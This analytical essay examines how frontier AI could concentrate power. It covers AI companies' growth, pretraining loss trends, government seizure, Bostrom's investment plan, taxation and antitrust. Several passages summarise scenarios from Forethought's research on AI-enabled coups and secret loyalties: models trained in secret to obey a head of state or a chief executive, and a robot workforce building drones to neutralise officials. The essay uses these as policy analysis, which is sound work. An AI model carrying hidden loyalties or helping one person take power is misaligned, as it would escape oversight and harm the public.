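Some of Anthropic's early growth also came from catching up with OpenAI. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that now it has caught up, its growth might fall to the rate of the whole field. The slower growth since May fits this. Revenue is also a poor measure of the danger Cotra describes, since a company that kept its best AI to itself would earn nothing directly from it.

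A more direct measure of technical progress appeared in November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyzes the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives a range of four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted.

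This kink in the graph may be the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, but a company catching up with where it should have been would produce the same kink. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems and then used the research and compute it had accumulated. Older data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) support this explanation, since pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

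Other measures don't show the same jump. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's own index has a matching break. One reason may be that much of what makes a model useful isn't reflected in its loss. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss. Much of the 22-point difference between them came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

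AI seems to have sped up AI research modestly so far. A heavily redacted study that METR published in November suggested that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In an argument summarized in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from an eightfold rise in the code merged per contributor that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of individual Anthropic researchers. At double the usual pace, a three-month lead would equal about 7 points on Epoch's index, compared with 35 points in the tenfold case.

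Choosing a research direction is also a plausible bottleneck. Models are much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. If people still have to choose the direction, part of the feedback loop will run at human speed. That may not last long, however. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

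The leading companies keep overtaking each other. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) reports that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and took the lead when it did. In a later comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a gap of about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate.

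By November 2026 the best public models from the two companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when doing real work there. Which model ranks higher depends on the task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering, one of the skills that matter most for automating AI research.

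No company is escaping at present, but a tie doesn't refute Cotra's scenario, which begins with companies a few months apart and needs only a much faster feedback loop. The comparison also covers only publicly available models. OpenAI's own data include an unreleased model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2, and a government relying on public rankings wouldn't have known about it until OpenAI decided to publish.

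Pachocki published the data partly to help companies agree on when to slow down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as a commitment by each company not to pass certain levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in response but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. A company could stay within the limit while making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, or use the pause to find better training methods. The limits would also be voluntary, so even the company most tempted to break away would decide for itself whether to stop.

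Even if the leading companies stay this close, power could still become concentrated in other hands. According to the author's reply to a reader of *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, if OpenAI and Anthropic remain neck and neck, the group most likely to dominate everyone else is a faction within the US government, together with a few critical developers inside the companies.

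## The view that government seizure is the greater danger

A faction inside the US government would need to control frontier AI to dominate everyone else, and the quickest way to gain control would be to seize the AI from the company that had it. People who fear this mostly agree with Thompson that the state has the force to do it. They want to use law, ownership and geography to make seizure as hard as possible.

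### AI that obeys one person

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI far more advanced than today's would remove this check. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and could run robots that replace soldiers. If it obeyed the head of state above everything else, he could seize power without persuading anyone to help him. Strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work.

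Military AI could end up loyal to a president without anyone planning a coup. The president is already commander-in-chief, so asking that the AI follow his orders sounds reasonable. Developers may find it hard to specify what the AI should do when the president insists that an order is legal and a court disagrees. In a war, the armed forces might deploy the system before anyone had settled that question.

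In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state seizes power without robot soldiers. He puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best models for himself. He uses them to win elections by a landslide, watch the population and prosecute his opponents selectively. Then he stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually so few checks remain that he can dissolve the legislature.

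A dominant AI company would make the first step much easier. If several developers were about equally good, the head of state would have to take over all of them, since any he missed could expose what he was doing or sell AI to his opponents. If one company were far ahead, he would only need to seize that one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar argument about merging AI projects under the government. A merger would leave fewer independent centers of power and fewer outsiders with the expertise to notice that someone had made the AI secretly loyal. The merged project could have checks and balances, but a government could reverse those policies more easily than a company can escape its competitors. The paper tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good.

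This danger is still some way off. A government that seized an AI company today would need its researchers, and in jhallard's scenario they leave. Forethought expects AI to make this kind of human refusal irrelevant. As AI takes over more of the research, the researchers' departure will matter less, so a would-be autocrat would gain relatively little from seizing a company now and much more from doing so later.

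A chief executive could also use loyal AI to take power. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to plant secret loyalties in a model. In another of its scenarios, the government tries to break up a company with a near monopoly, and the chief executive has his robot workforce build tiny drones to neutralize key officials. So the argument is against anyone having sole control of frontier AI. It counts against seizure in particular because the state already has police and an army, and because history has many more examples of people abusing state power. Soldiers and political elites carried out most of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and there is no comparable record of companies overthrowing their host states. But no company has ever had AI like this, so the record is a weak guide.

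### Ball on private property

The other arguments against seizure apply to the AI that exists now. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote *Clawed* for Hyperdimensional in March 2026, after he had left the government and during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Ball concedes that the government had a point, because it doesn't sound right for a private company to restrict what the military does with technology. Contractors do this all the time, but usually for technical reasons. A manufacturer might say its fighter jet isn't certified above a certain altitude, while Anthropic's terms were closer to telling the air force not to fly that high. Ball thinks the military probably shouldn't accept such terms. But two administrations had accepted them. The government could have canceled the contract and rewritten its procurement rules to keep such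 terms out of future ones. Ball called Hegseth's threat to the company's other business an intention to commit "corporate murder".

He asks readers to imagine the military offering to buy everyone's Google search data and threatening to blacklist Google if it declined. He sees no difference in principle. The government wouldn't quite be stealing, because it would pay, but an owner who can't set terms or refuse to sell doesn't have much of a property right.

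In an interview for EconTalk (2026), Ball added that this would make other countries trust the United States less. When he worked in government, he used to tell foreign officials who were nervous about American politics to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which is much more stable. That reassurance means little if the government can dictate Microsoft's terms.

Ball's argument still allows the state considerable power, since his alternative was a procurement rule that would apply to every contractor. This distinction between a general rule and a punishment works well when there are several companies, but it would be much harder to draw if one company dominated the economy, because almost any law about frontier AI would then be a law about that company. Judges and voters would have to look instead at how the government acted, meaning whether the legislature had passed a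 law and whether the company could challenge it in court. Ball writes that "passing a law" is increasingly a joke in America, so he is asking the government to use a procedure that he thinks barely works.

Ball has since joined OpenAI to work on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). But he also worries about corporate power. In an interview with Wiblin, he expressed concern about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion, about 23 times Anthropic's value in early December.

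### The government as part-owner

A government could gain influence over a company without taking all of it. In June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, David Sacks warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). Many American conservatives fear a central bank digital currency, but Sacks told them to be more afraid of a "central government AI", which could rewrite history, monitor citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior.

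In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, cites US Steel as an example of partial government ownership. The Trump administration used its special stake in the company to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer expects officials with a similar stake in an AI company to pressure it over what its models tell people. He also expects companies to focus on pleasing officials instead of customers, which would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China.

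But officials can do much of this without owning a stake. Thierer himself complains that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licenses over coverage he disliked, and the government held no shares in those broadcasters. The steel case shows only that a stake gives officials one more way to apply pressure.

Public ownership might also make the government too lenient with AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that a president who owed voters a regular AI dividend would want to keep profits high, especially before an election, and so would hesitate to stop companies from taking excessive risks.

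Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. But taxes could create the same incentive if one company paid a large part of them. Forethought compares this to the resource curse, in which governments that rely on oil revenue become less accountable because they no longer need their citizens' taxes. A government that relied on taxes from a dominant AI company could also become less accountable, even if it owned no shares in the company.

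### Bostrom's plan to make seizure costly

The most detailed plan for limiting the state comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies build AGI under government safety rules, that people all over the world can invest in them, and that governments make it hard for themselves to take the companies over. He thinks the present situation already comes fairly close, so the plan is partly a case against moving further away from it. It has three main protections:

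- **Wide ownership.** The company sells shares worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares carry more votes than others, and those might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.
- **Pledges.** The host government promises at the start, and repeats regularly, that it won't nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes. Ideally it puts this into laws and treaties.
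- **Dispersed assets.** The company keeps many of its data centers in other countries, and perhaps model weights too, so that no government can capture everything by seizing what is on its own territory.

Bostrom also suggests a remote off switch in case the US government seized the company. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's American data centers, which would run only as long as enough messages arrived. Two thirds of the countries would have to act together to shut the data centers down.

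The investors are central to his plan. Politicians, wealthy families and pension funds that own shares would lose money if the government took the company, so they'd oppose a seizure. Multinationals that build in countries with unreliable courts often bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. Foreign powers that shared in the profits might also feel less need to race the company or sabotage it.

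Bostrom thinks AI companies need this protection more than defense contractors do. Defense contractors hire lobbyists and former officials, and they put factories in politically important districts. An AI company could also hire lobbyists and former officials, but it would employ few people relative to its value, and the public might blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere. If it also made enormous profits, it would be a "tempting political target".

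Bostrom's plan still leaves the state a good deal of power. The government could ban unsafe products, halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, vet technical staff, and place its own representatives inside the company. It could also collect ordinary taxes and add higher brackets, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or above 1% of GDP. Bostrom objects only when rates approach 100%, or when a government singles the company out for punitive taxes.

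In the version with several companies, competition law would continue as usual. In the version with only one, the government could waive antitrust enforcement and hold back competitors while the company bought them up. Bostrom doesn't favor either version. The single-company version would deliberately create something close to an economically dominant AI company, and the government would give up the power to break up, expropriate or nationalize it, keeping only a limited power to tax it.

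### Who would own a nationalized project

Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude most of the world, since only about 4.2% of people live in the United States. This is a reason to doubt the common assumption that public ownership is fairer than private ownership.

Bostrom compares an American project with a company that has global shareholders using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. When a fraction *p* of the population owns something in equal shares and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. An American project that belonged equally to all Americans would therefore score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that stock ownership worldwide scores between 0.90 and 0.92, so ownership of the company would be slightly less unequal. Taxes on its profits would spread the gains further.

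The result changes if more countries take part. The United States and the European Union together have a little under 10% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all their citizens would score about 0.90 on the same formula, as good as the stock market. Bostrom's calculation is therefore a much stronger argument against nationalization by one country than against public ownership in general. Among Americans alone, the calculation would favor nationalization, because the richest 1% own 54% of American public equities.

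It also measures who gets the money, which can be very different from who decides, as Anthropic's share structure shows.

Forethought's note on world government suggests that preventing control by one person matters far more than giving the whole world a say. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people with a say multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only ten or so. On this reasoning, whether seizure makes control by one person more likely matters more than whether foreigners own shares.

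### A good government needs some of the same powers

Suppose an elected government discovered that the chief executive of a dominant AI company had secretly trained its models to obey him. The government might need to take over the company's model weights and data centers within days. Under Bostrom's plan, some of these would be abroad, a group of foreign governments could switch off the rest, and many influential people would lose money if the government took over.

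The pledges not to nationalize are the worst protection in this respect, because a law-abiding government would hesitate to break them, while a would-be dictator would repeal or ignore them. Data centers abroad obstruct both about equally. Shareholders don't distinguish well between the two either, since a strict safety law can cost them money just as a seizure can.

Bostrom's best answer is that his plan limits a government's power to seize an AI company but still lets it stop the company's work. He calls this a dual veto because the company and the government can each block a dangerous project, whereas only the government can block a project it runs itself. A good government could still halt the rogue chief executive's work, and the plan would make it hard for a bad government to take the AI for itself.

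In practice, these powers are hard to separate. A government that can halt a company's work can threaten to do so until the company hands over what it wants, much as the Pentagon tried to get its way by threatening Anthropic's other business. A company with data centers abroad might also keep working there after its host state ordered it to stop, so dispersing data centers weakens a power that Bostrom wants to keep. And a veto is little use against someone who acts in secret. When a reader asked what would happen if a company used its AGI to try to take over the world, Bostrom replied that the host government could introduce safeguards, such as watching AI companies closely. His plan therefore relies on a strong government to prevent a takeover, even though the plan's other protections could hinder that government.

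Some protections require somebody to judge what the government is doing, which makes them better at stopping a bad government without also stopping a good one. A court can allow a lawful seizure and block an unlawful one, as long as the executive obeys it. The off switch could work similarly if the countries with keys used them only against abuses, though they would also have their own interests to consider.

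Forethought recommends limits on government use of AI that would apply whoever owned the company. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and the armed forces should buy AI from several independent developers. These rules would leave an elected government free to seize a dangerous company, while making it harder for a president to turn that company's AI against the country. But buying from several developers requires several good ones, which an economy with a dominant AI company might not have.

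### Legitimacy and the alternatives

An elected government also has a better claim to this kind of power than shareholders do. Forethought argues that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to handle political power. By default, a private company's AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society, whereas voters can at least remove a president.

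The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related objection in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He thinks the founders and early investors of AI companies have made human extinction more likely, and he finds it hard to accept a plan that legitimizes their enormous gains. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate wealth retroactively from people who followed the existing rules, and that higher taxes could still redistribute much of it.

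On legitimacy, Bostrom answers that a government project might not stay democratic. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A national AI project could be just as secret. A project run by the United Nations would represent more people, but powerful governments may never agree to it, and setting it up could take too long. The coalition of democracies that Forethought prefers faces the same difficulties, although the other members could resist if one became authoritarian.

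Bostrom says he doesn't hold his view with great conviction, and his comparison is strongest when the alternative is a secret project run by one government. He says much less about another realistic alternative, in which AI companies stay private and the government regulates and taxes them without promising not to take them over. That is roughly the situation in the United States today.

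## Taxing an AI company or breaking it up

A government that leaves a dominant AI company in private hands can still tax it or break it up. In the United States, Congress can raise a company's taxes without showing that it did anything wrong, but a company that reinvests most of its income has little taxable profit. Breaking up the company would reduce its power directly, but the government would first have to prove in court that the company broke the law, which takes years.

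### Why a fast-growing company pays little tax

American corporations pay a federal tax of 21% on their taxable profit, which is their income minus the deductions Congress allows. Businesses used to deduct the cost of long-lived equipment over several years, but a 2025 law lets them deduct all of it in the first year. The rule is permanent and covers eligible property acquired after January 19, 2025, according to IRS guidance (2026).

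Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $500 billion before investment and spends $450 billion of it on data centers. If it deducts the $450 billion at once, it pays 21% of the remaining $50 billion, or $10.5 billion, which is 2.1% of its profit before investment. If it had invested nothing, it would have owed $105 billion.

The example slightly understates the company's tax. Chips and servers can be deducted immediately, but companies have to write off many business buildings over up to 40 years, according to Frazier & Deeter's *IRS Explains New 100% Depreciation for Real Property Used in Qualified Production*. If a tenth of the spending went on such buildings, the tax would be about $19.7 billion, still under 4% of what the company made. A 15% minimum tax that Congress passed in 2022 wouldn't change this much, because companies can use the same fast deductions for equipment when they calculate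 it. The minimum tax does limit other tax breaks, and it cut Meta's gain from the 2025 law by $16 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law*.

Actual tax bills are also low. In *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, Gardner (2026) found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported $315 billion of US profits for 2025 and paid 4.9% of that in federal corporate income tax. Gardner works at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank. Across 706 profitable corporations, ITEP found an average rate of 10.4%, the lowest in more than 40 years of its studies. Investment is only part of the reason. Of the $13.7 billion that Meta saved, ITEP attributes $3.9 billion to tax breaks for research and $4.3 billion to stock options.

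Immediate deduction postpones much of the tax, because a company can deduct each data center only once. If the company in the example stopped investing, it would owe the full $105 billion the next year. Many economists like immediate deduction for a related reason. When a company spends $100 on chips, the deduction saves it $21 in tax, so in effect the company puts in $79 and the government $21. If the chips bring in $110 a year later, the company pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90, a 10% return on its $79. The government also makes 10% on its $21. If the chips bring in $300 instead, the government gets $63, three times what it put in.

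*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) explains that a tax that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of an investment falls only on economic rents, which are returns above what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile. The tax therefore doesn't discourage investments that are only just worthwhile, but it still takes a share of the very profitable ones. This requires that companies can't also deduct interest and that the government treats losses the same way as gains. American companies can deduct a good deal of interest, so the tax system may end up subsidizing data centers that they build with borrowed money.

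The timing is the problem for a government that worries about control. In the example, the government has in effect put $94.5 billion into the company's data centers in one year without getting any shares or votes. It gets a good return only once the company stops spending nearly all its income on new data centers. If that takes ten years, the largest tax bills will arrive when the company is most able to resist them.

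Congress could avoid this by again making companies spread their deductions over several years. If the company's investment had doubled every year and it had to deduct each year's spending evenly over five years, it could deduct only about $174 billion this year. At the same 21% rate, it would owe about $68 billion in tax, more than six times as much.

### Taxes on excess profits, AI use and capital

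Congress could also raise the rate on unusually high profits, as it did in both world wars and the Korean War. In the Second World War, the top rate of the excess profits tax reached 95%. A company paid the tax only on profits above a normal level, which it could choose to calculate from either its average prewar earnings or a set return on its invested capital.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, has no ordinary years to use as a baseline, so Congress would need something like the second measure. Suppose the company in the example has $1 trillion of invested capital and Congress treats 8% as a normal return, which exempts the first $80 billion of profit. With immediate deduction, as under today's rules, its taxable profit is only $50 billion, so it owes no excess-profits tax even at the wartime rate of 95%. With deductions spread over five years, its taxable profit is about $326 billion and it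 owes about $233 billion in excess-profits tax.

It's also hard to tell which profits are excessive. If investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI companies and nine of them fail, the tenth has to return $100 billion just for the investors to break even. Its profits look enormous, but a tax that took most of them would make the next ten companies a bad investment. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish rents that investors could expect in advance from high returns that only reward them for taking a risk. They think the government could tax true rents at rates close to 100% without discouraging investment, but accept that these rents are hard to identify. Telling the two apart is less of a problem once a company is dominant, since the risk it took years ago can't justify monopoly prices indefinitely.

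A tax on AI use would not depend on the company's profit. The government might charge for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The company would owe the tax on its sales even if it reinvested every dollar, and it would gain less from moving its profits abroad. But a dominant company could pass much of the tax on to its customers, who would have no other supplier. Korinek and Lockwood support taxing tokens that people consume directly, which governments could do through existing sales taxes. They oppose taxing tokens that businesses use to make other things, and would mostly leave compute untaxed for now, because taxing either would distort production and discourage investment. Businesses would probably buy most of a dominant company's output, so following this advice would leave much less to tax.

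The government may need new taxes even if it doesn't want to control AI companies. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that if AI replaces workers and the share of income going to capital approaches 100%, the most a government can raise by taxing labor approaches zero as a share of output. They propose first shifting taxes towards consumption. But consumption taxes would also raise too little if AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest most of what the economy produces.

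For that case, they model an economy in which an AI owns all the capital and people can consume only what the government collects from it in tax. A higher tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to tax later. In the simplest version, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the government takes 4% of the capital each year. Under other plausible assumptions, the rate is about 11%. A 4% tax on a company with $1 trillion of capital would raise $40 billion a year, however much the company reinvested.

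The model assumes the government can collect the tax, so it can't show whether a dominant company would pay. It does suggest a modest rate could be enough if it applied to the right thing. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the analysis.

### Taxes instead of shares

Senator Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the largest AI companies has also drawn opposition from the left. The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *We Already Have Everything We Need to Regulate AI*, argues that if the government wants half of Anthropic's money, it can tax the company. A tax can apply to every company above a certain size, so officials don't have to guess which ones will succeed or give today's leading companies a permanent advantage. It also doesn't turn voters into shareholders who want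 OpenAI bailed out, or give a corrupt administration a portfolio it can use as a slush fund. If the government wants to stop a company from doing something, it can pass a law instead of arguing in the boardroom.

Nolan is right about the government's legal authority, and a tax is much easier to reverse than a purchase of half a company. But Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so half of its profit would currently be worth very little, while half of its shares would be worth about $1 trillion. Shares have value today because investors expect profits later, but an income tax collects nothing until those profits arrive. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a proposal by some scholars to combine the two by having companies pay taxes in shares.

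Taxes also do little to change who controls the technology. A company that paid half its profits to the Treasury would have less money for chips, but it would still decide what its models do and who can use them. Besides taxes, Nolan wants strong unions inside AI companies as a separate check, because he worries that lobbying will keep taxes and laws too weak. That check depends on the companies still needing many workers.

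### What the government has to prove

US law doesn't forbid a company to be dominant. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, forbids it to gain or keep a monopoly by illegitimate means. A monopoly case has four main steps:

1. The government investigates the company and files a suit.
2. Both sides collect evidence, and a judge holds a trial. The government has to define a market, show that the company has monopoly power in it, and show that anticompetitive conduct helped it get or keep that power.
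3. If the government wins, the judge holds a second hearing to choose a remedy.
4. Either side can appeal, and the company can ask for a pause in the remedy while it does so.

A case against a dominant AI company could fail at the second step. If customers chose the company because its models were far better, it would have broken no law, even if it earned a tenth of the country's income. The government would have a better case if the company had signed exclusive contracts for most of the world's advanced chips to keep them from competitors.

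The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that it had used its contracts to illegally maintain its monopoly in search. Google had about 89% of the market and was paying $26.3 billion a year by 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). These deals covered half of all searches. They deprived competitors of the user data they needed to improve, which kept Google's results better and helped it win the next round of deals.

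### Where the Google cases stand

Even so, Mehta didn't break Google up. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell Chrome, its web browser. He applied the rule that a more drastic remedy requires stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly, and found the proof too weak for a forced sale. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, though not on exclusive terms, because banning the payments might hurt Apple and other companies that receive them.

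Instead, Google has to give qualified competitors some of its data, including a one-time copy of part of its search index. It also has to supply them with search results and text ads for five years. In the first year a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries, and this limit falls over time so that competitors have to build their own search engines. AI companies that plan to compete in search can qualify too.

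Both sides have appealed. Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government wants the ban on payments but hasn't appealed the ruling on Chrome, so Google will keep its browser even if the government gets everything it is asking for. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court hadn't scheduled one when the government filed its brief on October 21. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedy (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

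A second case against Google, over the tools that websites use to sell advertising, ended similarly. The government sued in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had broken the law. In an opinion released in September 2026, she refused to make Google sell the tools. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found Google had competed illegally and then let it keep the means of doing so. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The complaint has some legal support, since the Supreme Court has called forced sales the most effective antitrust remedy. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

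The US government has failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up a large technology company, and still has trials ahead against Amazon and Apple (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). The third failure was against Meta, in a case filed in December 2020. In November 2025, a judge ruled that the government had to show that Meta still had a monopoly, and found that it didn't. Competition from AI also made Judge Mehta more willing to let Google keep paying to be the default search engine. A long case can therefore hurt the government by giving the company time to grow and the market time to change before the judge rules.

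### How much a company can grow during a case

The search case took almost five years from the suit to the ruling on remedies. A company that triples in size every year grows 243-fold in five years.

| Stage of the Google search case | Years after the suit | Growth if a company tripled yearly | Growth if it doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google found liable, August 2024 | 3.8 | 64-fold | 14-fold |
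| Ruling on remedies, September 2025 | 4.9 | 210-fold | 29-fold |
| Appeal still undecided, December 2026 | 6.1 | 840-fold | 70-fold |

If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from its present pace, it would pass $3 trillion, about a tenth of US GDP, in less than three and a half years. If the government sued today and the case moved as fast as the one against Google, by then the court would still not have ruled on whether the company had broken the law. If revenue doubled every year instead, it would pass $3 trillion in about five and a half years. By that time the judge would have chosen a remedy, but an appeal might still be undecided. Both scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and no large company could keep tripling its revenue for six years, because it would outgrow the economy.

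Google's case wasn't unusually slow. The government's suit against IBM lasted 13 years, and its suit against AT&T took eight years to settle (Bove, 2023, *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*).

Congress could act faster by changing the law. In 1933 it gave American banks one year to separate ordinary banking from investment banking, without anyone having to prove a monopoly. But court challenges to a 1935 law that broke up the holding companies controlling most electric utilities lasted until 1946. A law that named a single AI company might also violate the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial, so Congress would probably have to write a rule for all AI developers above a certain size, even if only one company was that large.

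### How to divide an AI company

Suppose a judge ordered a dominant AI company to split into three competitors. Some of its most valuable assets would be easier to divide than a factory or a telephone network, because each successor could get a complete copy of the weights, the training code, the data and the records of past experiments. On the first day, all three could sell the same model, and a government department that depended on it would have three suppliers instead of one. However, all three would have to protect the weights from theft.

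Compute is harder to divide. Each chip can go to only one successor, and training a frontier model takes many chips working closely together. A successor with a third of the chips might be unable to train the next model on schedule and could fall behind foreign competitors. The judge would also have to divide long-term contracts with cloud providers and chipmakers, which might not want to rely on three smaller customers.

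A judge breaking up an AI company can assign research teams to each successor company but can't make the researchers stay. In California, they can join another successor the next day. The best researchers may soon be working together again if they want to.

The judge would also have to decide who controls the successors. In an ordinary break-up, shareholders get shares in each new company. If all three successors kept Anthropic's present share structure, the founders would have a majority of the general shareholder vote in each, so the companies would have little reason to compete.

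Another approach is to split the company by activity. One business could own the data centers and rent them to every AI developer on equal terms, while another developed the models. This would help competitors that lacked compute, but it would leave a single company with the best model. A judge could also copy the search remedy and make the company share its weights with qualified competitors. A one-time copy of a search index is useful for years as a starting point, but a copy of a frontier model could be out of date in months, so the company would have to share each new model. It would then have less reason to spend money developing them.

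Even an equal split might not last. Suppose two successors start at the same size, and one triples every year while the other grows by a factor of 2.5. After five years, the first has about 71% of their combined business. The gap could widen much faster if AI did most of the research. The government could sue again, but it would need new evidence of illegal conduct, and the larger company might have pulled ahead just by making a better model.

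## Taking shares, expropriating and nationalizing

The breakup of a dominant AI company might not last, and taxing the company leaves its managers in charge. A government that owned enough of the company could replace those managers without proving in court that they had broken the law. Whether it could gain that much control depends on what voting rights its shares carried and whether it had to pay for the shares.

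### How much control a stake gives

The US government has recently become a shareholder in many private companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* cites a count of 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, spread over several agencies. Two of the best-known stakes show that a larger investment doesn't always bring more control. The government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 10% of its shares, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government made its approval conditional on receiving a golden share, which is a special share that carries powers over particular decisions. The government paid nothing for it and receives no dividends, but the president can veto steps such as moving the headquarters abroad.

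| Kind of stake | What the government pays | What control it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Donated stake of about 5% | Nothing | Few votes, or none |
| Purchased minority stake, as in Intel | The agreed price | Whatever the contract allows |
| Golden share, as in US Steel | Nothing, if the company needs an official approval | A veto over listed decisions |
| Half of all shares through a levy | Nothing if it is a tax, market value if it is a taking | Enough votes to block most decisions |
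| Nationalization of the whole company | Market value | Power to replace the board and managers |

*The Shareholder in Chief* (Puri, 2026) explains that President Donald Trump was able to start taking shares in companies without Congress because his administration could use its existing powers as leverage whenever a company wanted its help. A Republican bill described in Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) would write the practice into law. This kind of bargaining works on a company that needs something from the government. A dominant AI company wouldn't need a grant, but it might still want export licenses or permission to buy a competitor.

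### The proposals of 2026

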